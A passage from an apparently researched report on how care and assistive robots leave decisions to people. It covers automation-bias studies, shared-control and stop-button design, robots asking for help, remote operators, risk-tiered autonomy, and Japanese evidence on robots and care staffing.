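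Participants' trust followed the quality of the advice, averaging 5.17 out of 7 after good advice and 3.22 after bad, with almost no difference between the robot and the computer. But they found the robot more sociable, and their opinions of whether it was deceptive or suspicious changed less than their opinions of the computer when the advice got worse. The researchers welcomed this tolerance because any robot will sometimes give poor advice. It could also be a hazard if staff keep forgiving a likeable robot they ought to report.

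The team then tried the robot on a real labour ward for three hours. It read the handwritten whiteboard with a camera and asked the user to confirm its reading. This was a sensible precaution because the software had correctly classified only about 84 per cent of handwriting samples in earlier tests. Three users asked it ten questions, such as where to move the patient in a particular room. Seven exchanges succeeded, and the other three failed because of background noise. A doctor thought the robot might share out work more fairly than hospitals that always give the next patient to a junior nurse, while the two nurses saw it mainly as a training tool. The team did not test whether the users would have noticed bad advice.

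### A thousand suggestions

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 5 per cent are bad, and staff judge 89 per cent of both the good and the bad ones correctly. Staff then stop about 44 of the 50 bad suggestions and let about 6 through. They also refuse about 104 of the 950 good ones. About seven in ten of their refusals are therefore wrong, even though staff judge almost nine in ten suggestions correctly.

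Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two mistakes cost. In the inequality for judging a veto, L was the harm a bad suggestion does and G the loss from refusing a good one. If asking costs no time at all, the veto pays only if

0.05 × 0.89 × L > 0.95 × 0.11 × G

which means that L has to be more than about 2.3 times G. If only 1 per cent of suggestions are bad, L has to be more than 12 times G. A dropped patient easily meets that standard when the alternative is a short wait for a second carer. A late load of linen doesn't.

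The rates would probably not stay at 89 per cent in practice. About half the suggestions in the experiment were bad, so it made sense to be suspicious. Staff who see one bad suggestion in twenty learn that approving is nearly always right, and would probably refuse fewer good suggestions and miss more bad ones. Suppose they refused 2 per cent of the good ones and caught 60 per cent of the bad ones (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 suggestions, they would turn down only 19 good ones but let 20 bad ones through. The ward would run more smoothly, but 14 more mistakes would affect patients. Staff could catch even fewer bad suggestions on a quiet night because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people cannot watch attentively for long when little happens.

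### Following a faulty robot

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a more worrying result. A robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a room, and half of them saw it do the job badly. Minutes later, artificial smoke and a fire alarm signalled an emergency, and all 26 followed the robot.

In the experiment described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In some trials the robot went into the wrong room first and drove round in circles. In others it stopped, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. When the volunteers later opened the door and saw smoke, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. The whole project involved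 42 volunteers, most of them students. They questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Other explanations are more favorable to the volunteers, who did not know the building well and might reasonably have assumed that a robot made for emergencies had information about the fire. Some may also have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger.

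The maternity staff, by contrast, knew their work, could check each suggestion against the simulated ward and had many attempts. In a care home, a nurse who has worked there for ten years is like the maternity staff, but an agency worker who hears a fire alarm on her first night is closer to the students.

### Do people and machines decide better together?

People can catch some of a machine's errors and still do no better than the machine alone, because they also spoil some of its good decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

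The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. One set of experiments used the same design for three tasks, and two of those tasks show this contrast.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
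| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This fits the maternity experiment, and it supports giving nurses the final decision about pain or fear while leaving a delivery schedule to the robot. It also implies that as AI improves, involving a human reviewer will make the answer worse in more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews, unless the reviewer has information that the machine lacks.

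The average mostly reflects one way of sharing the work, in which the AI gives its input and a person makes the final decision. Over 95 per cent of the systems studied worked this way. Three experiments instead gave people and AI separate parts of a task, with encouraging but statistically inconclusive results. Because the pooled experiments measured performance, their average also cannot show whether a patient is entitled to have a person decide.

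Older research on automation points to a different danger: staff may cope less well when the machine fails. A review that pooled 18 experiments found that more automation improved routine work but left people less able to handle failures, especially when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information. By that reasoning, a screen that shows which residents are moving is safer to depend on than a robot that decides whom to visit, because the worker still has to think about who needs her. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces, where parts interact in unexpected ways. A care home at night is probably such a workplace, so the finding is better treated as a warning than as a rule for choosing equipment.

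### Newer experiments with clinicians

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have confirmed that wrong advice does harm. They used AI predictions or written advice, so they test the judgement staff would need with a robot, but not the effects of its noise, movement and physical presence.

In the experiment closest to ordinary nursing, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested three kinds of AI support for recognising patients on the verge of an emergency, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses (*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*). Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, but inaccurate ones made it much worse, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. A supplier's accuracy figure for the machine does not measure how its mistakes affect nurses' performance,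 and the researchers argue in Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that hospitals should evaluate the person and the machine together.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time without AI, but only 50 per cent of the time when they saw a wrong AI prediction. Accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training, and by 10 among physicians, though the study was too small to test that difference properly.

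The researchers also tried replacing the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". Accuracy recovered only to 55 per cent, and clinicians failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 per cent when they worked without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The same could happen if a robot reports that it cannot assess a resident and a busy worker takes the message to mean that nothing is wrong. The researchers knew which predictions to hide because they already had the diagnoses, but a real system has to guess which of its predictions are wrong.

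Teaching people about AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically, and they were free to ignore its advice. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those who received advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

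Explanations have not reliably helped either. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a study of 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. In an earlier experiment with 457 clinicians, summarised in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and pictures explaining its predictions did not significantly reduce that loss. Staff may therefore find a robot more convincing when it explains its plan, but no easier to check.

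Underreliance gets less attention, perhaps because a missed benefit seldom leads to an inquiry. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors who could use it gained only a small part of that advantage, perhaps because they distrusted its answers or asked it poor questions.

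These experiments measure how much a wrong suggestion harms a decision, but they cannot show how many patients would be harmed in a year because they included far more planted errors than a hospital would tolerate.

### What helps people catch mistakes

Expertise helps people notice a machine's mistakes, but even experts can miss most of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

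Staff can also lose expertise. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, who became worse at detection without AI after routinely working with it. This finding strengthens the case for having nurses sort one medication round a week by hand.

Independent information matters at least as much. The dizzy man's nurse needed to know how he had been since lunch, and she could not have learned that from an explanation of why the robot chose his tablets. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces overreliance. On a medication round, the handset could prompt the nurse to say whether the resident seems well before it shows the cup.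 This would take more time, and it would work only if the nurse went to look at the resident.

Staff also need independent information to catch problems that the machine does not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, from research in aviation and monitoring, that automation leads people to overlook such problems. Tests that ask staff to accept or reject suggestions miss this kind of error. If the bed sensor in room 12 gives no alert when the woman climbs out of bed, the night worker has no alert to accept or reject and will find out only if she still makes her rounds.

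*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' reliance on AI, describes earlier findings on time pressure as contradictory and suggests that its effect depends on the task. Two seconds were enough to reject an occupied room, but properly checking the dizzy man's tablets took two minutes. An employer therefore can't set one review time for everything a robot does. It has to work out how long a competent person needs to find the errors that matter in each task, then check whether the rota allows that much time.

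People also need to find out when they were wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and they regained all 9 when the system withheld those predictions. Clinicians new to the tools lost 12 points and regained only 3. The first group may have learned from experience how to treat the tools, but its members were also older and more often physicians, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

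Care workers quickly learn when an alarm was false, but they may never learn that they approved something they should have refused. A worker who answers a false alarm finds the resident asleep and knows at once that the sensor was wrong. If she approves the wrong tablet and the resident falls two hours later, everyone may blame his age. Over time, she gets more reasons to ignore warnings and hardly any to doubt her approvals. The care home could correct this by checking what happened after a sample of her approvals and refusals and telling her the results, including when she was right to refuse.

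## How robots are built to leave decisions to people

A care worker can correct a robot only at the moments its designers have provided for. Designers can have the robot wait for approval before it acts, mix a person's steering with its own as it moves, let someone stop it partway, or ask for help when it is unsure. Many robots combine these designs. One that waits for a nurse's "yes" before leaving the storeroom may also have a stop button, and may call her if it can't find the patient.

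### Approval before the robot acts

In the simplest design, the robot describes its next action and stays still until a person approves it. A hurried nurse may approve without reading the description, for example during a medication round. Even if she reads it, she may miss a problem because the description is incomplete. "Help the resident in room 4 to sit up" doesn't specify how fast the robot will pull or on which arm. An approval can also go out of date. A lift that was sensible at nine o'clock may be a bad idea at ten if the resident has since become dizzy.

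Scheduling a robot's tasks in advance makes it more likely that the carer's approval will be out of date when the robot acts. *Toward Integrating Care Robots into Senior Living Facilities* (Stegner, 2025) describes a tablet program with which carers assign tasks to two robots, possibly long before the robots carry them out. Under Stegner's design guidelines, the robot asks the resident's permission at the bedside before doing what the carer assigned, then describes its actions as it goes. If the resident is upset, the robot alerts the carer, who comes to comfort the resident while the robot does other work. Asking at the bedside brings the approval up to date and gives the resident a say, though a resident with dementia may say yes to whatever a machine asks.

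### Sharing the steering

Nobody can approve each movement of a wheelchair or walking frame, because the direction changes too often. In shared control, the device instead combines the person's command with its own plan:

u = (1 − a)·u_person + a·u_robot

Here u is the movement the device makes, u_person is what the person commands, u_robot is what the robot would do alone, and a is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot does). Dragan and Srinivasa showed in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) that many older kinds of assistance fit this rule, including devices that push the user away from obstacles and robot arms that take over just before a grasp.

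For example, a woman might be pushing a motorised walking frame down a corridor at 0.6 metres a second. A laundry trolley stands 1.8 metres ahead, so she will reach it in three seconds, and she has to move half a metre sideways to clear it. She hasn't noticed it and is steering straight ahead. The robot would move left at 0.3 metres a second.

| Robot's share (a) | Sideways speed | Sideways distance in three seconds | Result |
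|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m/s | 0 m | Hits the trolley |
| 0.5 | 0.15 m/s | 0.45 m | Clips the trolley |
| 0.7 | 0.21 m/s | 0.63 m | Clears the trolley |

Blending can also cause a collision that the user or the robot alone would have avoided. If the woman sees the trolley and steers right at 0.3 metres a second while the robot steers left at the same speed, either command alone would clear it, but with a = 0.5 the two cancel out and the frame goes straight into it. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proved that this kind of blending is not in general the best method when safety, efficiency and agreement with the user all count.

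Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) therefore put a safety check after the blend in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. Let h be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin. At each step, the check limits how much h may shrink, and the limit falls to zero as h does. In a simplified version where h may at most halve, a frame 0.4 metres outside the margin could move 0.2 metres closer in one step and 0.1 in the next, without ever crossing the margin. Many older systems only penalise closeness to obstacles, so a strong enough command can outweigh the penalty. In simulations and a virtual-reality trial with ten people, the new check kept a robot arm further from obstacles without hurting its performance, and participants felt safer. The check doesn't perfectly guarantee safety, because the software meets the limit only approximately.

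### Who gets how much of the steering

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the robot's share of control should rise with its confidence that it has guessed the person's goal. One simple measure of confidence is c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the guessed goal and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is two metres, the robot's confidence that a person is heading for a particular chair is 0.75 when they are half a metre from it. A timid design keeps the robot's share low even when the robot is confident, while an aggressive one gives it a large share even when it is unsure. The eight people who tried the system preferred aggressive help with hard tasks and disagreed about easy ones. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), by the same researchers, concluded that the robot's share should also depend on its confidence in the user and on who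 the user is. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let people, some of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust the rule for themselves by describing what they wanted, which gave them authority over the design as well as the device.

A robot may guess the goal correctly and still be bad at reaching it. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, accordingly multiply its confidence in the goal by its confidence in its own ability:

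a = σ(5 × (goal confidence × ability confidence − 0.4) − disagreement)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Disagreement is 0 when the person and the robot want to move in the same direction and 1 when they want to move in opposite directions. The software estimates the robot's ability by generating four possible movements for the same situation, and its confidence in that ability falls if the movements are scattered or jerky. If the robot has a confidence of 0.9 in the goal but only 0.3 in its ability, its share is 0.34 when it agrees with the person and 0.16 when it wants to move the opposite way. A rule based on the goal alone would give it shares of 0.92 and 0.82 in those two cases.

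Twelve people tested the rule by picking up and stacking small objects with a robot arm. They succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with the rule, 83 per cent without any help, 44 per cent when a depended only on the goal and disagreement, and 10 per cent when a was fixed at 0.5. The rule led to only four more successes in 48 trials than manual control, and everyone did the manual round first, so practice may explain the difference. The much lower success rates with the two simpler rules are more convincing evidence that badly adjusted help can be much worse than none.

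*CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 21 people without disabilities drove a powered wheelchair round obstacles in a corridor. Under shared control, the chair gave more weight to their commands the more often they used the joystick. They had 18 collisions with shared control, 27 when they drove manually and 158 when the chair drove itself. The difference between shared and manual control could be due to chance, or to practice, since shared control always came last. Shared control did take less effort than manual driving. People used the joystick 14 per cent of the time instead of 61 per cent, and finished about 20 seconds sooner. People who depend on a powered wheelchair may get different results, since they have far more practice at driving one and some have less control of their hands.

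*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a trade-off in which too little automation leaves the user with a lot of work, while too much can erode their sense of control. The user usually sees only the resulting movement and can't tell how much of it was their own. This matters after an accident, when the maker may point out that the user was steering. A device that recorded the user's commands, its own commands and the weight given to each would at least show how much the user was steering.

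### Stopping a robot that is already moving

Some robots start by themselves and leave people to intervene. The person may see a countdown on a handset, or just the robot coming down the corridor, and can cancel or stop it. This fails if nobody is watching, and it can fail if the person reacts too slowly. At its top speed of 1.4 km/h, the Berlin ward robot travels nearly 60 centimetres in the second and a half a nurse might take to react. That distance hardly matters in an empty corridor, but it would matter if a robot arm were moving towards a patient's face.

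Stopping can itself be dangerous. If a robot freezes halfway through lifting a man, it leaves him hanging in the air, where he may panic or slip. The safe response depends on how far the lift has gone. Before the sling takes his weight, the robot can let go. Once he is in the air, it should usually lower him slowly onto the bed or chair, but if someone has moved the chair away, it has to hold him until help arrives. A robot that supports a walking resident should not stop suddenly either, because she may fall over it. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue more generally in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that a robot should not always stop when it detects that it is uncertain or incapable.

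The designer therefore has to decide what "stop" will do at each stage, beyond what legal safety standards require, and staff have to know this too. A worker who expects the button to lower the man will lose seconds if it only freezes the lift, so separate "hold" and "lower" buttons may be safer than one. The man should also be able to make the robot hold or lower him, since he may feel the sling slipping before anyone can see it.

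### Asking for help when unsure

A robot that could detect when it was likely to be wrong would not need constant supervision. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents an influential method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option. The robot discards every option that scores below a threshold. If one option is left, the robot goes ahead, and if more than one is left, it asks a person to choose.

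In one published example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If, for illustration, the threshold were 0.2 and the scores were 0.55 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal bowl and 0.10 for anything else, both bowls would pass and the robot would ask which one. With scores of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl would pass, and the robot would put it in without asking.

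The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses practice cases for which people have already marked the right answer. If the right option should pass at least 85 per cent of the time and there are 19 practice cases, the method calculates (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17 and sets the threshold at the 17th-highest score the model gave to a right answer. If the three lowest of these scores were 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20, the threshold would be 0.20. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which took someone between an hour and a half and four hours to mark. For tasks with several steps, they used the lowest score in each sequence so the guarantee covered the whole task.

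The guarantee is that the robot, with help, will complete at least the chosen share of tasks. It rests on four assumptions:

- New situations come from the same mix as the practice cases.
- The robot has correctly identified the objects around it.
- The person gives the right answer when asked.
- The robot can physically do what it has decided to do.

A care home could break all of these conditions in one night if the robot was calibrated by day, the room is dark, a tired worker taps the top option and the cup is too slippery to grip. The guarantee is also only an average. A robot that completes 85 per cent of its tasks overall may complete 95 per cent of the easy ones and far fewer of those that matter most. For lifting people, 85 per cent would be far too low. To guarantee 99.9 per cent, the method needs at least 999 practice cases. With fewer, it keeps every option, so the robot always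 asks.

A robot can need frequent help to reach even a modest success rate. When a robot arm had to sort toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 per cent, it completed 74 per cent of its tasks and asked for help at 58 per cent of steps. It completed only 38 per cent when it never asked. In a kitchen task, plans made with a language model that was worse at choosing among the options still met the target, but the share of cases in which the robot needed help rose from 67 to 86 per cent. A hospital that compares only success rates could therefore buy a robot with a worse model and not realise that it would need more help from nurses.

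Yuan and colleagues dropped Ren and colleagues' assumption that the robot could carry out any plan it chose. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, describes the outcomes in words and adds "none of the above" as an option. If only one outcome passes the threshold, the robot acts. If several pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction. When instructions were ambiguous, asking raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a similar system that never asked.

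When Yuan and colleagues had a robot put a cup in the right bin, people had to intervene for 6 per cent of its time steps. The figure was 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 per cent when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its software disagreed. But the researchers counted a spoken answer as a single time step, because speaking is easier than moving the robot's arm. This understates the burden on a nurse who has to leave a patient to answer.

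The worst failure occurs when the model is confident but wrong, because only the wrong option passes the threshold and the robot doesn't ask for help. Newer robots that turn images and instructions directly into movement add another difficulty because they act through a long series of small steps. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested ways for such robots to detect when they need help. It concluded that conformal prediction was a useful baseline, but that these robots need methods designed for actions that unfold over time.

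### What language models change

People can instruct these robots in ordinary words, but the robot then has to work out what they left unsaid. Yuan and colleagues told a robot to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", which leaves far less unsaid than a care worker's "make her comfortable". When every movement the robot had generated led to the right-hand hole, the language model strongly favoured that answer and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed. The researchers reduced the problem by making the model list the possible meanings before it judged the movements.

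The model's estimate of what someone wants can also change from moment to moment. In one example from Du and colleagues, the estimate switched between goals 24 times during a single task. The researchers smoothed the estimates by giving weight to earlier ones, which cut the switches to two. But smoothing can also delay the robot's response to a real change of mind. If a man decides he doesn't want his tea after all, the software may treat the change as noise for a second or two.

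Qiu and colleagues report that developers of care robots commonly try to limit the danger by giving the model written restrictions, such as a rule against offering medical advice. In a few studies, the model turns spoken commands into physical actions, but only from a limited set of robot functions. A limited set is the stronger protection because the robot can't perform functions outside it, whereas a model may misapply a written rule. The limited set also means the developer decides in advance what a resident can ask for.

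Qiu and colleagues describe a study in which people with dementia found a voice-controlled robot harder to use than a speaker or a tablet because they had to remember the robot's name before it would respond. That requirement is dangerous when someone needs the robot to let go of her arm. The robot should respond to "stop" without its name, in any accent, and preferably from anyone in the room.

### The time it takes to answer

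Suppose a care home has six robots, each of which asks for help four times an hour, and each request takes two minutes to answer. One worker answering them all would spend 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 minutes of every hour on requests, leaving 12 minutes for the residents. If requests arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about four minutes before she can start on one, even if she does nothing else. (The wait would be somewhat shorter if robots made no new requests while waiting.) Halving the number of requests would cut the average wait to about 40 seconds, so on a busy floor even a small improvement in the robots can shorten waits considerably.

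Two minutes may also be an underestimate, because the worker has to stop what she is doing and find her place again. Stegner found that carers in assisted living already switch constantly between residents. One carer, partway through getting a resident ready for bed, leaves to help two others while the first waits half-dressed. Kim (2026), in *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics*, warns that a robot that escalates too often will cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts. Staff then approve the robot's requests for help without reading them.

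Some of these requests don't need to go to staff, since the resident can say where she wants her water. The robot can save routine questions for a quiet moment. For trivial tasks, a manager can accept more mistakes. A robot that leaves the water on the wrong side of the bed one time in seven may be better than one that interrupts a nurse to ask, provided the resident can reach both sides.

### When the person is outside the building

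Another way to relieve staff is to send the requests to remote operators. Makers of humanoid robots already rely on them, partly because the robots can do so little by themselves. The American-Norwegian company 1X sells NEO, a household humanoid, for $20,000 or $499 a month. In February 2026, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that NEO could do only the most basic tasks alone and that an employee would steer it through the rest. The Chinese maker Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will need a remote operator at first.

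Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, describes how people remotely operate 1X's NEO robot. The owner books a session and gives the operator access by voice or phone. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through cameras in the robot's head. Rings of light at the robot's ears change colour to show that a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the video and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter. At an early press demonstration, a human operator steered NEO throughout, and the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

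In a private home, the owner decides whether to let the operator in. In a care home, the manager would probably book the session, but the operator would be looking into a resident's bedroom, so the resident should have to agree as well. The privacy protections also work less well in a care home. Blurring a resident's face hides the wince that a carer would take as a sign to stop, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't help in the room where many residents need help most.

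The operator's employer matters too. A nurse works for the hospital and has a professional duty to the patient, whereas a 1X operator works for a company that uses the sessions to train its AI, though owners can refuse to share their data. The company has good reason to want the robot to finish the job and to try difficult ones. If the operator wants to carry on and the nurse beside the bed wants to stop, the nurse should be able to override the operator immediately, without having to call the company. The robot also needs a safe response if the connection fails, because losing the signal in the middle of a lift is as dangerous as a badly designed stop button.

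Remote operators could still be useful in care. One person could answer robots' requests from several buildings at night, as long as the answers don't depend on knowing the residents. An operator can tell a robot that the grey shape in the corridor is a laundry trolley, or steer it out of a lift. In a shop, a remote worker could use a shelf-stocking robot to pick up a bottle it has dropped. But a resident should decide for herself whether she wants to get up, and a remote operator is badly placed to judge whether she can do so safely. Residents may also dislike remote operation even when it works, because people who imagined household robots in an experiment by Yang and colleagues felt least in control when a remote professional was steering.

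### Matching the robot's freedom to the risk

A robot needs more supervision for some tasks than for others. Kim, a nursing researcher, proposes that nurses sort a robot's tasks into four zones by clinical risk.

| Zone | What the robot may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Act without asking | Carrying supplies between a storeroom and the nurses' station |
| Nurse-confirmed | Act after a nurse has checked | Delivering items to a particular patient's room |
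| Gated | Nothing at first, then more as it passes each test | Helping to reposition a patient |
| Prohibited | Nothing, ever | Giving medicines, making clinical decisions |

Nurses would train the robot in a virtual copy of their own ward. They would correct its movements, label unsafe actions and explain why, and decide when it has to ask for help. Before the robot moved on to riskier work, somebody would have to approve its technical performance and its effects on workload, nurses' trust and the quality of care. If its performance got worse, it would have to go back a stage, which would be especially valuable after a bad software update.

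Nobody has yet tested the framework. People who think the better decision-maker should decide would reject its permanent prohibitions, which would stop a robot from giving medicines even if it did so more safely than nurses. Kim answers that clinical judgement is the core of safe care and belongs to nurses. That answer rests on the first view of who should decide, rather than on a finding about risk.

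The zones also classify tasks, but risk often depends on the patient. A glass of water is harmless to most people but dangerous to a man who can't swallow safely. Kim's scheme would probably prevent that delivery, because a nurse has to confirm deliveries to a particular room. But the same rule would keep the robot out of room 12 until a nurse approved the trip, and on the night shift that wait is riskier than letting the robot go. A nurse could solve the problem by approving that trip in advance for residents who have agreed to it and are likely to fall, while still requiring the robot to ask before it touches anyone. She would then have to rate the risk of the robot doing nothing as well as the risk of it acting.

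## Do robots support care staff or take their place?

A robot that calls for help needs someone free to respond, and the employer decides how many staff are available. Managers who buy robots usually promise that they will support staff, while many care workers expect them to replace somebody. Both can be right about the same home. A robot takes nobody's job if the home can't fill its vacancies. But if the home buys sensors and then leaves a retiring worker's post empty, the remaining staff have more residents to look after, even though nobody was dismissed.

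Counting jobs therefore gives only part of the answer. Working hours, workload and the care each resident gets affect staff and residents more directly. Researchers have mostly counted employees, probably because managers can report that number easily.

Most of the evidence comes from Japan, where regional governments began subsidising care robots in 2015. Japan is short of care workers. Mizokawa (2026) reports in *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* that 64 per cent of special nursing homes, where people usually stay for the rest of their lives, said in a late 2025 survey that they had too few staff, and the average shortfall was 5.5 people. Japan will need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, some 570,000 more than it had in 2022, according to 厚生労働省's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a set of slides from the health ministry.

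### More staff, mostly on flexible contracts

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; journal version 2025) draws on surveys of Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. The surveys covered each home's robots, the tasks the robots did and the staff the home employed. Homes that added robots also tended to employ more people and keep them longer. The link was strongest for monitoring robots and for non-regular staff, who often work part-time on flexible contracts with fewer benefits.

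The effect was not large. According to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a 10 per cent increase in robots was associated with about 0.3 per cent more caregivers. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with a 3 per cent rise in staff, or about 1.2 extra caregivers or nurses.

Care seemed to improve in some ways. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, restrained residents less and had fewer cases of bed sores. The lower use of restraint makes sense, because workers who know at once when a resident is getting up have less reason to keep him in bed by force. But mobility robots, which help residents move about, were associated with more falls. Some of those falls may have happened because residents were walking more, and others may have been caused by the robots, but the surveys can't separate the two.

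They also cannot show that robots caused any of this. A good manager may be the reason a home buys robots, hires more people and uses fewer restraints. The two surveys spanned the pandemic, which disrupted staffing and care in nursing homes for reasons unrelated to robots.

### Using subsidies to look for cause and effect

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, tried to avoid this problem by using older data from 857 Japanese nursing homes in 2017. About 26 per cent of them had a robot. Monitoring robots were the most common, in 15 per cent of homes, and 8 per cent had a device to help with lifting.

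Their method relies on Japan's prefectures, which planned how many robots to subsidise each year and typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) a robot. A generous plan makes a home more likely to buy a robot. If it affects staffing in no other way, then any extra staff in generous prefectures must be due to the robots. The size of the effect comes from a division:

effect of robots on staffing = difference in staffing between prefectures ÷ difference in robot adoption

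Eggleston and colleagues estimate that adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 per cent and the number of nurses by 39 per cent. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had robots by about 43 percentage points. The estimates imply that it also raised the number of care workers by about 12 per cent. Dividing the second effect by the first gives roughly 28 per cent, the estimate for care workers.

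The increase was in non-regular care workers, whose number roughly doubled from an average of about 12, while the number of regular employees did not change significantly. Homes with robots were also 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 per cent increase means nearly 12 more people, in many cases after the home had bought bed sensors. A plain comparison of homes with and without robots, adjusted for their other characteristics, gave a difference of only 4 per cent, which could be due to chance. About a third of homes initially had trouble keeping staff, so a drop of 26 points would mean robots almost eliminated the problem. Prefectures with generous robot subsidies may also have helped homes in other ways. The researchers allowed for separate recruitment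 subsidies and checked that job markets were similar in prefectures with and without robot subsidies, but they can't rule this out completely.

Eggleston and colleagues also had no data on hours. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two who each work half the week, its headcount rises by one without giving residents any extra care. They acknowledge that staffing measured in full-time equivalents may not have changed at all. The study is therefore decent evidence against the fear that early care robots caused large staff losses in nursing homes, but weak evidence that they increased total staff time.

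The shift to part-time staff also matters for who makes the final decision. Someone who works two evenings a week has less chance to learn how a particular resident looks when he is well, and she would need that knowledge to overrule a robot.

### The claim that robots could do 62 per cent of nursing

In the Chinese study *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) calculated that robots could take over 62.37 per cent of the direct nursing work on ordinary hospital wards, although no robots worked on the wards they studied.

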